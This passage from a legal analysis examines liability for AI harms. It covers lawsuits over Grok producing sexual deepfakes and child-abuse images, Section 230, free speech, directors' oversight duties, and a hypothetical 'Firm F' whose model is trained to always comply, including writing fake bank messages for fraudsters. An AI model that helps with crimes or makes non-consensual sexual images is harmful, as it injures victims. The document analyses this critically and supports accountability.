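Courts that weigh risks against benefits consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Claimants often need an expert to describe a hypothetical design, but against Firm F they could point to the same model trained under an instruction with one more sentence. On the earlier figures, at β = 1, that sentence would have cut compliance with criminal requests from 50% to about 0.3%, for $300,000. Firm F would have to show that the safer model's mistaken refusals of honest users would have done more harm than the crimes.

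In *Doe v. X.AI*, Rios alleges that Grok is defective because it has no safeguard for consent, creates and spreads sexual deepfakes, and cannot delete its own posts when the person depicted asks. She pleads in the alternative a manufacturing defect, which normally means that a product left the factory different from what its maker intended. A model that helps with crimes despite training meant to prevent it might fit that description, but Firm F's model would not, because it does what the firm asked for in its labelling instruction.

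Other states make design claims harder. A Texas claimant has to prove that a safer alternative design existed, whereas *Barker* puts the burden of justifying the design on the company. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product law counts only risks that a company could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not it actually foresaw them.

A claimant also has to persuade the court that an AI model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design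 rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

The distinction between product features and ideas helps the Grok claimants, because a tool that undresses people in photographs looks more like a feature. It is less helpful to someone harmed by written advice. The EU's new product liability directive expressly treats software as a product and makes it easier for claimants to obtain a company's documents. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

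### Federal claims over child abuse images

Three girls from Tennessee filed *Doe 1 v. X.AI* on 16 March 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026) alleges that a man used a phone app built on Grok to turn ordinary photographs of them, including one from a school yearbook and another from a beach holiday, into sexual images. The complaint cites a police investigator who said the man traded images of one girl in group chats with hundreds of other users. Police arrested him in late December 2025.

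The complaint contains 13 claims, including negligence and defective design. The three most distinctive are under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child abuse offences sue the offender. Victims can recover their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. They can sue without a criminal conviction but must prove that the defendant committed the offence.

A good motive may not help the defendant. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a lawyer had edited innocent photographs of two girls into sexual images and used them in court to show how hard it was to tell real pictures from fakes. A federal appeals court upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl.

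The offences in *Doe 1* also require knowledge. Boland knew exactly what he was making, but Grok makes images without anyone at xAI looking at them. The girls' lawyers argue that xAI produced, possessed and distributed the images because Grok runs on the company's servers. They also allege that Musk and other decision-makers knew Grok would make sexual images of children once it could make them of adults, because developers cannot reliably restrict such a model to images of adults.

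If that technical claim is right, it is strong evidence that xAI knew of the general risk, but it doesn't establish that anyone knew about the pictures of these three girls. A labelling instruction could be evidence of more specific knowledge. If annotators had ranked sexual images of children as good answers, and managers had known this and used the rankings, xAI would have known much more than that misuse was possible. Business Insider's interviews with xAI workers who encountered such requests make this worth investigating, but they don't show which answers the workers had to prefer.

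### The July amendment and Stability AI

In July the girls' lawyers amended the complaint to add two claimants and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes image models that anyone can download. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms, says Jane Doe 4's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images from a photograph of her at age 11. He then allegedly traded them online. A relative of one of Jane Doe 5's classmates allegedly used Grok on a picture from her eighth-grade graduation.

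The amended complaint also alleges that xAI sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children a report on Jane Doe 4's case that included the original photograph but not the generated images or the user's IP address. Investigators allegedly asked for the address repeatedly and got no reply, which delayed them for weeks. If xAI filed such a report, it had some notice of a particular user and child. That notice may have come after Grok made the images, so the report is better evidence of how xAI handled a known crime than of how it trained the model.

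The allegations against Stability AI are closer to Firm F's case. Stability AI allegedly released a version of its model with stronger restrictions, found that it was less popular, and removed those restrictions from the next version. If so, it deliberately removed a limit for commercial reasons. Removing a limit would matter more for a downloadable model, which people can run without any filter.

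The amendment also changed the case against xAI. In March the three Tennessee girls blamed Grok for the images of them, but according to Michigan Public (2026), the new complaint says the man's app relied on Stability AI's tools. If so, Grok did not cause their injuries, however badly xAI trained it, and the case against xAI depends on the claims of Jane Does 4 and 5.

Damages under Masha's Law could vary enormously with what a court counts. For Jane Doe 4, the two possibilities are

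one award per victim = $150,000

one award per image = 7,000 × $150,000 = $1.05 billion

The March complaint uses both "per victim" and "per violation". The statute's wording favours "per victim", because it gives a victim either her actual damages or a fixed sum of $150,000. A class of 1,000 victims would still be entitled to $150 million.

### The survivor's suit over training data

A third proposed class action, filed on 26 August, concerns Grok's training data. The claimant is an adult whose abuser photographed her as a small child, and the pictures have circulated online for about two decades. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and then used Grok's output to train it further, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) adds that,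 according to the suit, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found AI-made images of her. She seeks at least $150,000 per violation and an order requiring xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds.

Part of her case, as CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* summarises it, is an inference that illegal images on X probably ended up in Grok's training data, because X's terms allow xAI to train Grok on what people post there. That may show that xAI possessed the images, but not that it did so knowingly, as Masha's Law requires. If she can prove knowledge, her claim over the training data has an advantage over the other suits, because possessing and copying the images would be xAI's own wrong, whatever users later asked Grok to do.

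### Consumer protection suits by Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence, under their states' consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards. In January, for example, X announced changes to stop people editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and that the companies were slow to act when users openly shared ways around the limits.

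The labelling instruction matters in a deception claim because it can contradict what the company told the public. If Firm F advertised that its model refuses to help with crime while telling annotators to mark refusals as failures, a state could compare the two statements to argue that the advertising was deceptive. It would not have to find a user who committed a crime. A court could make the same comparison with Musk's statement that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, if it ever obtains xAI's labelling instructions. A company that promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue for deception.

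Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, as well as an injunction and the companies' gains from the alleged violations. The total depends on what counts as one violation:

3 misleading statements × $2,500 = $7,500

1,000,000 misled account holders × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

On the day of filing, the Attorney General of Virginia (2026) referred to "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X", which suggests that the state will argue for a large number.

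A state can sometimes establish that a violation was "wilful" without direct proof that the company knew it was breaking the law. Oregon's statute covers a company that should have known. In Virginia, a court may infer wilfulness if a company carries on after formal notice from the attorney general. xAI had at least an informal warning, because 35 attorneys general demanded in January that it stop Grok generating these images, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

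Baltimore had already sued xAI in March. It claims that xAI broke the city's consumer protection law by promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant, according to GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*.

### Published system prompts and missing labelling instructions

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so its opponents could quote them before obtaining any internal documents. Rios cites one under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless another instruction imposed them. Martin and colleagues cite a version from 6 November 2025 that told Grok to "assume good intent", and said that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily imply that someone is underage. Virginia relies on the same wording.

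Both complaints acknowledge that another prompt instructed Grok not to create or distribute child sexual abuse material, even if fictional. So Grok's prompts resemble the version of Firm F's rule that requires compliance but states an exception. Rios objects that the exception did not cover sexual deepfakes of adult women.

Telling a model to assume good intent is not unusual, and OpenAI's Model Spec does so for unclear requests, alongside firm prohibitions. The sentence about teenagers in Grok's prompt is more damaging to xAI, because it told Grok how to resolve doubts about age when a mistake could produce an image of child abuse. xAI could reply that some teenagers are 18 or 19 and that people often call adult women girls. A more careful prompt would have told Grok to refuse sexual requests whenever it was unsure of someone's age.

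The file names of both prompts refer to versions of Grok 4, the chatbot, so the claimants will need evidence that the tools that made the pictures used the same prompts. Even then, the prompts would prove only what instructions xAI gave the model after training, not how xAI trained it.

In setting out the facts, neither Rios nor Martin and colleagues allege that xAI instructed annotators to prefer answers that complied with criminal requests. Martin and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as one of the industry's standard safeguards, and allege that xAI used none of them. Read literally, that would mean xAI did no such training, which is hard to reconcile with its hundreds of annotators. Martin and colleagues also cite Business Insider's investigation into those annotators, but only for its remark that xAI had "made explicit content part of Grok's DNA".

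News reports and lawyers' statements about the later complaints mention no such instruction either. If the claimants find one, they could add it to their allegations, because the duty of care that Martin and colleagues plead already covers Grok's "training".

### xAI's answers

After Virginia and Oregon sued, the company said that sexual content involving minors, whether real or AI-generated, "is abhorrent". In the statement, which Rankin quotes, it said that neither this content nor non-consensual explicit pictures of real people belong on X or in Grok. The company said it had quickly strengthened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image and video tool, and that it acts against the accounts of users who try to break its safeguards and notifies the police. It called trying to create this material a serious crime and said the individuals responsible should face prosecution.

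The company had taken a similar position earlier. On 14 January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and implied that users were mainly responsible for what it produced. The same month, xAI announced that Grok would no longer let anyone edit pictures of "real people in revealing clothing", according to Claims Journal (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that a reporter who asked about *Doe v. X.AI* received an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies".

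xAI relied on the same argument when it sued a user in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes a 12-page complaint against a South Carolina man whom police had already arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he broke its terms of service, and is asking a Texas federal court for damages and a permanent injunction. A claimant in London's High Court is meanwhile asking a judge to decide whether xAI is responsible for what its users make.

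The misuse argument is weak where users simply typed "Remove her clothes", as the *Doe v. X.AI* claimants say many did. The tighter protections are evidence that xAI reacted responsibly, but they also suggest that it could have introduced them sooner. American federal courts don't allow later improvements as proof of negligence or defective design, because allowing them would discourage companies from making improvements. Claimants may still use them if xAI denies that a safer design was feasible.

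### The rulings so far

Most rulings so far have concerned where the cases should proceed and who may stay anonymous. In *Doe v. X.AI*, the claimants filed an amended complaint on 1 May, according to MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026), and by July there were four claimants. xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to make them reveal their names. He refused on 30 July because he found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports.

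xAI also wanted to move the case to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The judge rejected both requests on 28 September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, has had less success with her New York suit against xAI over sexual deepfakes of her. By February her complaint contained 12 claims, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Elon Musk’s xAI sued again*). A federal judge denied her an emergency order in January (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026)). In July a judge refused to delay the case's transfer to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026)).

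Where the case is heard could affect the outcome. If a Texas court applies Texas law, St. Clair will have to prove that a safer design for Grok was possible. In California, xAI may have to justify the design it chose. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided the merits of any Grok suit.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. But the protection doesn't cover information that the service helped create or develop.

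In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court said that a website helps to develop illegal content if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. Martin and colleagues seem to have written their complaint with this test in mind. They allege that the photographs the user uploaded were lawful and became illegal only when the AI, at the user's request, altered them to show nudity.

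Firm F could reply that its model is a neutral tool because the always-comply rule treats a fraudster like anyone else. *Roommates* protects neutral tools, such as a search engine that some people use to find illegal material, but Firm F's model writes the fake bank message itself. Section 230 would be a much better defence if the fraudster had pasted in his own message and asked the model only to correct the spelling.

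The law may also protect X when users repost images that Grok made. It protects X less when Grok's own account posted the image, as in Doe's case. Since 2018, an exception has let some trafficking victims sue online services, which may explain why the March complaint includes a trafficking claim. However, in *Doe v. Reddit* (2022), an appeals court limited the exception to services that themselves knowingly took part in trafficking.

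### Free speech

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The ruling is useful to the Grok claimants, but it doesn't bind judges in California or Texas.

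Even if a model's output is speech, much of the material in these cases has little protection. The Supreme Court excluded child pornography from First Amendment protection in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), and several appeals courts have extended that exclusion to pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Fraud, such as the fake bank message, is also unprotected. The law on sexual deepfakes of adults is less settled, and a bikini picture is even harder to exclude. xAI's free speech defence is therefore stronger in *Doe v. X.AI* than in *Doe 1*.

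The First Amendment usually protects general information about crime, but intent to help criminals can remove that protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. For the purposes of its defence, the publisher conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. A labelling instruction to annotators to reward useful advice for fraudsters could establish the kind of intent that Paladin conceded. Firm F's always-comply rule would be weaker evidence.

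A company also weakens its Section 230 defence if it argues that a model's answers are the company's own speech, because Section 230 protects only information that somebody else provided. Firm F might make that argument by pointing to the labelling instruction, which proves that people chose what sort of answers the model should give. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and therefore refused it Section 230 immunity over a "blackout challenge" video it had recommended to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge.

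### The user's crime as an intervening cause

A defendant can sometimes avoid liability because someone else's later act was the real cause of the harm. xAI's argument that users are responsible fits this defence, since users requested every image and some of them were committing serious crimes.

The defence usually fails if the defendant's conduct was dangerous because of the risk of that later act. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him and killed another motorist by forcing his car off the road. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest. It also rejected a free speech defence.

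Firm F could hardly call a fraud unforeseeable if it had trained the model to help with fraud. That defence would be weaker still if the labelling instruction mentioned crime or the ranked pairs were full of criminal requests. However, deliberate crimes are less predictable than bad driving, and Firm F would have a better argument if a user combined several harmless answers in a way nobody had expected. Since January 2026, California law has barred AI developers from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation in other ways.

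A claimant still has to prove that the company's conduct made a difference to her, which is a separate question from foreseeability and, for a single instruction, largely a technical one. The user's guilt can also reduce what the company pays. In California, a negligent defendant pays only its own share of damages for distress. If a jury valued a victim's distress at $1 million and put 80% of the blame on the user, the company would owe

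$1,000,000 × 20% = $200,000

In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), the California Supreme Court denied this reduction to a defendant who acted intentionally. Proof that managers wanted the model to help with crime could therefore greatly increase the damages, even if the claimant could have won without that proof.

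## Directors' and officers' duty to oversee training

When a company pays damages or a fine, its shareholders bear the loss. They can sometimes recover the money for the company through a derivative suit, in which they sue the responsible directors and officers on its behalf. Firm F's shareholders would rely mainly on the duty of oversight, which requires directors and officers to set up a system for detecting legal violations and to act on its warnings.

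### Bad decisions and failures of governance

Courts rarely hold directors liable for decisions that turn out badly. Under the business judgment rule, American judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. If Firm F's board released its model three months early to beat a rival, and customers left because the model was unreliable, the shareholders would lose money but have no good claim. Without the rule, directors would risk their own savings whenever they took a commercial gamble.

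Directors fail at governance when they make no real attempt to find out whether the company is obeying the law, ignore evidence that it isn't, or choose to break the law. The business judgment rule is little help to them because it protects decisions. According to a Delaware ruling quoted in Open Casebook's *Stone v. Ritter*, the rule can cover a conscious decision to do nothing, but not directors who abdicated their role or never considered the matter.

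Careless directors can breach a separate duty of care, but they seldom have to pay damages for it. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company's charter excuse them from damages, even for gross carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law, so shareholders who blame a board for bad training usually need to prove bad faith.

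### The two routes to liability

Delaware's duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over allegations that included illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal violations reaches it.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had paid $50 million because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* quotes the two ways in which directors can breach it:

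- They "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- They had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings, which lawyers call "red flags".

The bank's directors won because they had set up a compliance programme and received regular reports, even though it had missed the violations.

A shareholder used the first route against the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014, but the complaint alleged that none reached the board. No board committee dealt with food safety, and nobody had to report on it to the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) held for the Delaware Supreme Court that the claim could proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice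 cream. The directors argued that managers had discussed operations with them and that Blue Bell had safety manuals and government inspections. Strine replied that managers discuss operations at every company's board meetings, and that routine compliance by managers doesn't mean the board was monitoring safety.

Two Boeing cases, decided by the same judge, show how much board records matter. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), shareholders sued over two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. They could show that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly, so the judge let the main claims proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million. After a door plug blew out of another Boeing aircraft in January 2024, shareholders sued again. By then the board was receiving detailed safety reports,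 and the judge dismissed the case on 13 August 2026.

The shareholders in the second case argued that the many reports of manufacturing problems were themselves red flags. According to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, the judge agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Nelles and her colleagues represented Boeing, so they have an interest in a broad reading of the ruling. But the judge's point is sound, because directors would want fewer reports if every report of a problem could be used against them.

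### Why most claims fail

Bad faith is a demanding test. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* quotes the 2026 ruling's requirement that directors "must know that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations". Even gross negligence is not enough. A lower standard would make part-time directors personally responsible for the misconduct of thousands of employees they never meet, and few capable people would take the job.

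Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. Before bringing a derivative suit, they must normally ask the board to sue, or allege specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially. In *Marchand*, the shareholder's claim against two executives at first failed because he had cast doubt on the impartiality of only seven directors and needed eight. The Supreme Court counted a former finance chief as the eighth because he owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a college building after him.

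A drawback of the standard is that a board can meet it with a reporting system that doesn't work well. Judges ask whether directors tried, so a claim that the system should have been better usually fails. A warning also has to be clear. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that it must signal illegality or impending damage to the company and be closely related to the harm that followed.

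### Officers and deliberate lawbreaking

Directors may meet only a handful of times a year, while officers such as the chief technology officer run the company every day. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) confirmed that officers also owe a duty of oversight, normally limited to their own area of responsibility. The case concerned David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, who was accused of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and had pulled an employee onto his lap at a company party. Laster held that a particularly serious warning sign might require an officer to speak up even about someone else's area.

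A claim that an officer breached this duty requires bad faith, as does a claim against a director. Laster also noted that officers must pass important information to their superiors and can be liable if they fail to do so through gross negligence. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors five weeks later in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). The claim against Fairhurst later failed on procedural grounds, according to Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive* (2023).

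Leaders who deliberately break the law for profit are in the worst legal position. In *Massey Energy* (2011), shareholders sued the leaders of a coal company after an explosion killed 29 miners, alleging that managers had knowingly put production ahead of safety law. The company had already pleaded guilty to safety crimes, and its chief executive had publicly called it silly to think that regulators knew more about mine safety than he did. Strine, then a Court of Chancery judge, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". A director who knowingly has a company break the law for profit is disloyal to it, however much money it earns.

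Strine thought the claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but he refused to block Massey's sale to another coal company. In a 2017 opinion available on FindLaw, the court dismissed the case because the shareholders no longer owned shares in Massey after the sale and so had lost the right to sue on its behalf.

### Could Firm F's shareholders win?

Suppose Firm F is a Delaware company that has paid $200 million to settle victims' claims. Its board met six times in the year before the settlement and discussed revenue, hiring and data centres. The board had no committee for the model's safety, and nobody was required to report to it on what the model would help users do. Firm F makes only one product, as Blue Bell did, so the comparison is close. The directors could say that managers had told them the model was "performing well", but the court rejected much the same argument from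 Blue Bell's directors.

The first route is especially useful when knowledge of the danger is scattered across the company, because ignorance doesn't protect directors who knew they had no way of finding out about the danger and never tried to create one.

Even a modest reporting system would probably defeat a claim that directors failed to set one up. The board doesn't have to read labelling instructions, because how much detail it receives is a business judgment. If a safety committee received quarterly test results on explosives and hacking but not on fraud, shareholders could argue only that the reports should have covered more. OpenAI's board has had a safety and security committee since 2024, which would make such a claim against its directors difficult.

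For the second route, suppose the committee learned that compliance with fraud requests had risen from 5% to 50% after the latest training run, and that police had linked 30 frauds to the model. If the directors ordered a correction, they acted in good faith even if it didn't work. But if they did nothing, then or after three more reports, a court could infer that they had consciously ignored a red flag. One line about "possible misuse" in an 80-page presentation would not be enough to support that inference.

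X's safety staff warned managers about sexual images. Those warnings would count against directors only if they reached the board. The managers' liability depends on whether they were officers and whether the images fell within their area of responsibility.

The directors' best argument may be that fraud by users is a business risk, not a violation of law by Firm F. Delaware courts give boards far more freedom over business risks than over legal violations. If Firm F isn't complicit in its users' frauds and broke no other law, even a decision to keep the always-comply rule for profit would not be the kind of lawbreaking that Strine condemned in *Massey*. The argument is much weaker for sexual images, because Britain and the EU now regulate the making or supply of the model itself. If a company's model can edit photographs and is available in Europe, the board therefore has a clear legal reason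 to ask how the company trains it to respond to requests for such images.

### Delaware, Nevada and Texas

American courts generally judge directors' duties under the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are incorporated in Delaware. xAI began as a Nevada company, and SpaceX, which later bought it, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have tried to attract companies by arguing that Delaware isn't friendly enough to directors.

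| State | What shareholders must prove to win damages over failed oversight |
|---|---|
| Delaware | Bad faith, including a conscious failure to set up or monitor a reporting system |
| Nevada | A breach of duty involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law |
| Texas, for listed companies and others that opt in | A breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers |

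In all three states, directors who knowingly break the law can be liable. The states differ most on directors who never set up a reporting system. In Nevada or Texas, those directors could argue that doing nothing isn't intentional misconduct. In *Chur v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2020), Nevada's Supreme Court held that a director can be liable only if they knew the conduct was wrongful.

Nevada's protection also applies without a charter clause and covers officers. A Delaware charter cannot excuse officers from damages for gross negligence in a derivative suit. An executive who carelessly failed to tell the board about a dangerous labelling instruction would therefore be better protected at a Nevada corporation.

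Texas lets listed companies, and some others, require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, that would mean

$1,000,000,000,000 × 3% = $30 billion

Former xAI shareholders may also have lost the right to sue on xAI's behalf when SpaceX bought the company, because Nevada follows a rule similar to the one that ended the *Massey* case.

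### What good control of labelling would look like

To avoid these claims and the harm that leads to them, a company needs a process for writing and checking labelling instructions. No law prescribes the whole process, but existing standards support each part.

| Control | What Firm F would do | Closest existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Make one executive responsible for all labelling instructions, with access to the board | US Sentencing Guidelines |
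| Legal review | Have a lawyer approve each instruction before annotators use it | US Justice Department guidance on compliance programmes |
| Criminal-request exception | Tell annotators to prefer refusal when a request seeks help with a crime | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Channel for questions | Answer annotators' questions promptly, including those from contractors' staff | US Sentencing Guidelines |
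| Version records | Keep each wording, its dates, who approved it and which pairs annotators ranked under it | EU code of practice |
| Testing before release | Measure refusal rates before and after each training run | California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice |

The Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when sentencing companies, can reduce the fine of a company that had an effective compliance programme. As Laster explains, they call for a senior person with overall responsibility, and for day-to-day compliance staff with adequate resources and direct access to the board. They also call for a system through which employees and agents can report possible crimes or seek guidance without fear of retaliation. The word "agents" could cover some contractors, but it is uncertain whether it covers a contracting firm's annotators.

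The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* is a list of questions for prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. The September 2024 version includes questions about how a company manages the legal risks of using AI and whether it has controls to limit the technology to its intended purposes. Prosecutors could apply those questions to a labelling instruction, although the guidance is mainly for companies that use AI in their business and doesn't mention annotators.

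SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, but the law doesn't mention annotators. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Firm F's 20 injuries, valued at $5 million in total, fall far below those thresholds.

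The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories fill in a documentation form describing how they annotated their data and what resources they used, and they must keep old versions for ten years after releasing the model. The form doesn't cover which answers annotators had to prefer. The code's safety chapter lists training a model to refuse certain requests as a possible safeguard, but only for the most capable models and for severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapter containing the form, though the AI Act still requires the company to document its training.

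None of these standards would have required Firm F to add the missing exception for fraud. But together the controls would probably have exposed the problem, even in the version where knowledge was scattered. A lawyer reviewing the instruction would have asked what happens to criminal requests. The data manager would have mentioned the filter, and the named owner would have had to ask the engineer whether it worked. A team leader at the contracting firm would have had somewhere to report thousands of fraud requests.

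Testing would provide a check if all of these people made mistakes. Suppose Firm F sends its model 300 different fraud requests, chosen at random from the kinds that users make, and the model refuses every one. If its true compliance rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

Firm F could then be fairly confident that the compliance rate is below 1%. If the rate were 50%, Firm F would see the problem within the first few requests. Firm F should run the test with and without its filter.

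### Designing AI to obey the law

These controls leave each company to decide what its model should refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should decide part of this for AI agents, defined as systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. They argue that an agent should serve its user loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as the core of criminal law. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever that benefits its user.

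One argument for requiring AI agents to obey the law draws on company law. Besides punishing companies after a crime, governments allow people to form companies only for lawful purposes, can dissolve persistent offenders, and require directors to watch for violations, as in *Caremark*. People also design AI agents, so governments could similarly require that these agents be disposed to obey the law from the start.

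A second argument comes from the law on human agents, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) identifies as the legal foundation of the proposal. An employee who commits a crime on her boss's orders is still responsible for it, so she has a reason to refuse. If Firm F told a clerk to write fake bank messages, he might worry about prison. A model does not fear prison, and training it to always comply removes the refusals that could serve in place of that fear.

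O'Keefe and colleagues think their argument is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure how far it should extend to private companies. Firm F's chatbot, which only writes answers, is a less urgent case than an agent that could also send the messages and collect the money.

One objection is that the law is often unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might predict how a court would rule, but they acknowledge that some legal questions never reach a court. When making that prediction, the agent would also have to ignore improper ways of winning, such as hiding evidence or bribing a judge. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on human intent, which is hard to apply to AI, and that others don't cover acts that are harmless when one person does them but harmful at AI's speed and scale.

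Laws also differ from place to place. The EU's ban on intimate images exempts images of adults who consent, but Minnesota's law, now on hold, does not. A model that obeyed the strictest law everywhere would refuse lawful requests in most places, and it might apply one government's ban on criticism to users everywhere. Applying local law instead would require knowing where each user is, and could still help a repressive government enforce that ban at home.

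The objection is a good reason not to require obedience to every law, but it is much weaker for crimes that almost every country punishes, such as murder, extortion and fraud. A requirement limited to those crimes would still cover the fake bank message. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest a milder rule for private developers, who would have to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they follow them. If that duty extended to chatbots, Firm F would have to either disclose that its model had no instruction to obey the law or give it one.

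## What evidence would prove it

Suppose a fraudster sends the fake bank message that Firm F's model wrote, and the woman who lost her money sues the company. Her lawyer would try to prove five things:

- The labelling instruction existed.
- Annotators followed it.
- Training on their rankings changed the model.
- The change led to her loss.
- Responsible people at Firm F knew the risk.

The plaintiff can win a negligence or design claim without the last item, but she needs it for punitive damages. A prosecutor needs most of the same evidence, although complicity law doesn't require proof that the fraud would have failed without the model.

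### The instruction and the annotators

A leaked copy of the instruction doesn't prove that anyone used it. Firm F could reply that it was a draft, that it was used only in an internal test, or that annotators had another document with an exception for criminal requests. The lawyer should ask for every version of the instruction, with its dates, the approver's name and a reference number linking it to a batch of ranked pairs. The contracting firm may have its own copies, which are useful if Firm F's records have gaps.

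Published rules can help establish dates. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) cites versions of OpenAI's Model Spec from May 2024, February 2025 and April 2025. A lawyer could compare each version with the instructions annotators were reading that month. Many companies publish less, and *SpecEval* suggests this may be because written rules about a model's behaviour make it easier to hold its developer liable.

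The ranked pairs are the best evidence that annotators followed the rule. Suppose Firm F's records include 2,000 pairs in which the request was plainly criminal and only one of the two answers complied. If annotators preferred the compliant answer in 1,900 of them, they were following the rule. If the same annotators had preferred it in only 300 of 2,000 similar pairs before the rule took effect, the rule is very probably why they changed.

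Firm F might say that the annotators' preferences were their own opinions. Quality-control scores could refute that if supervisors marked annotators down for preferring refusals. A better answer for Firm F would be that criminal requests made up a tiny part of the data. Assessing that answer would require a technical test of how that part of the data affected the model.

### What managers knew

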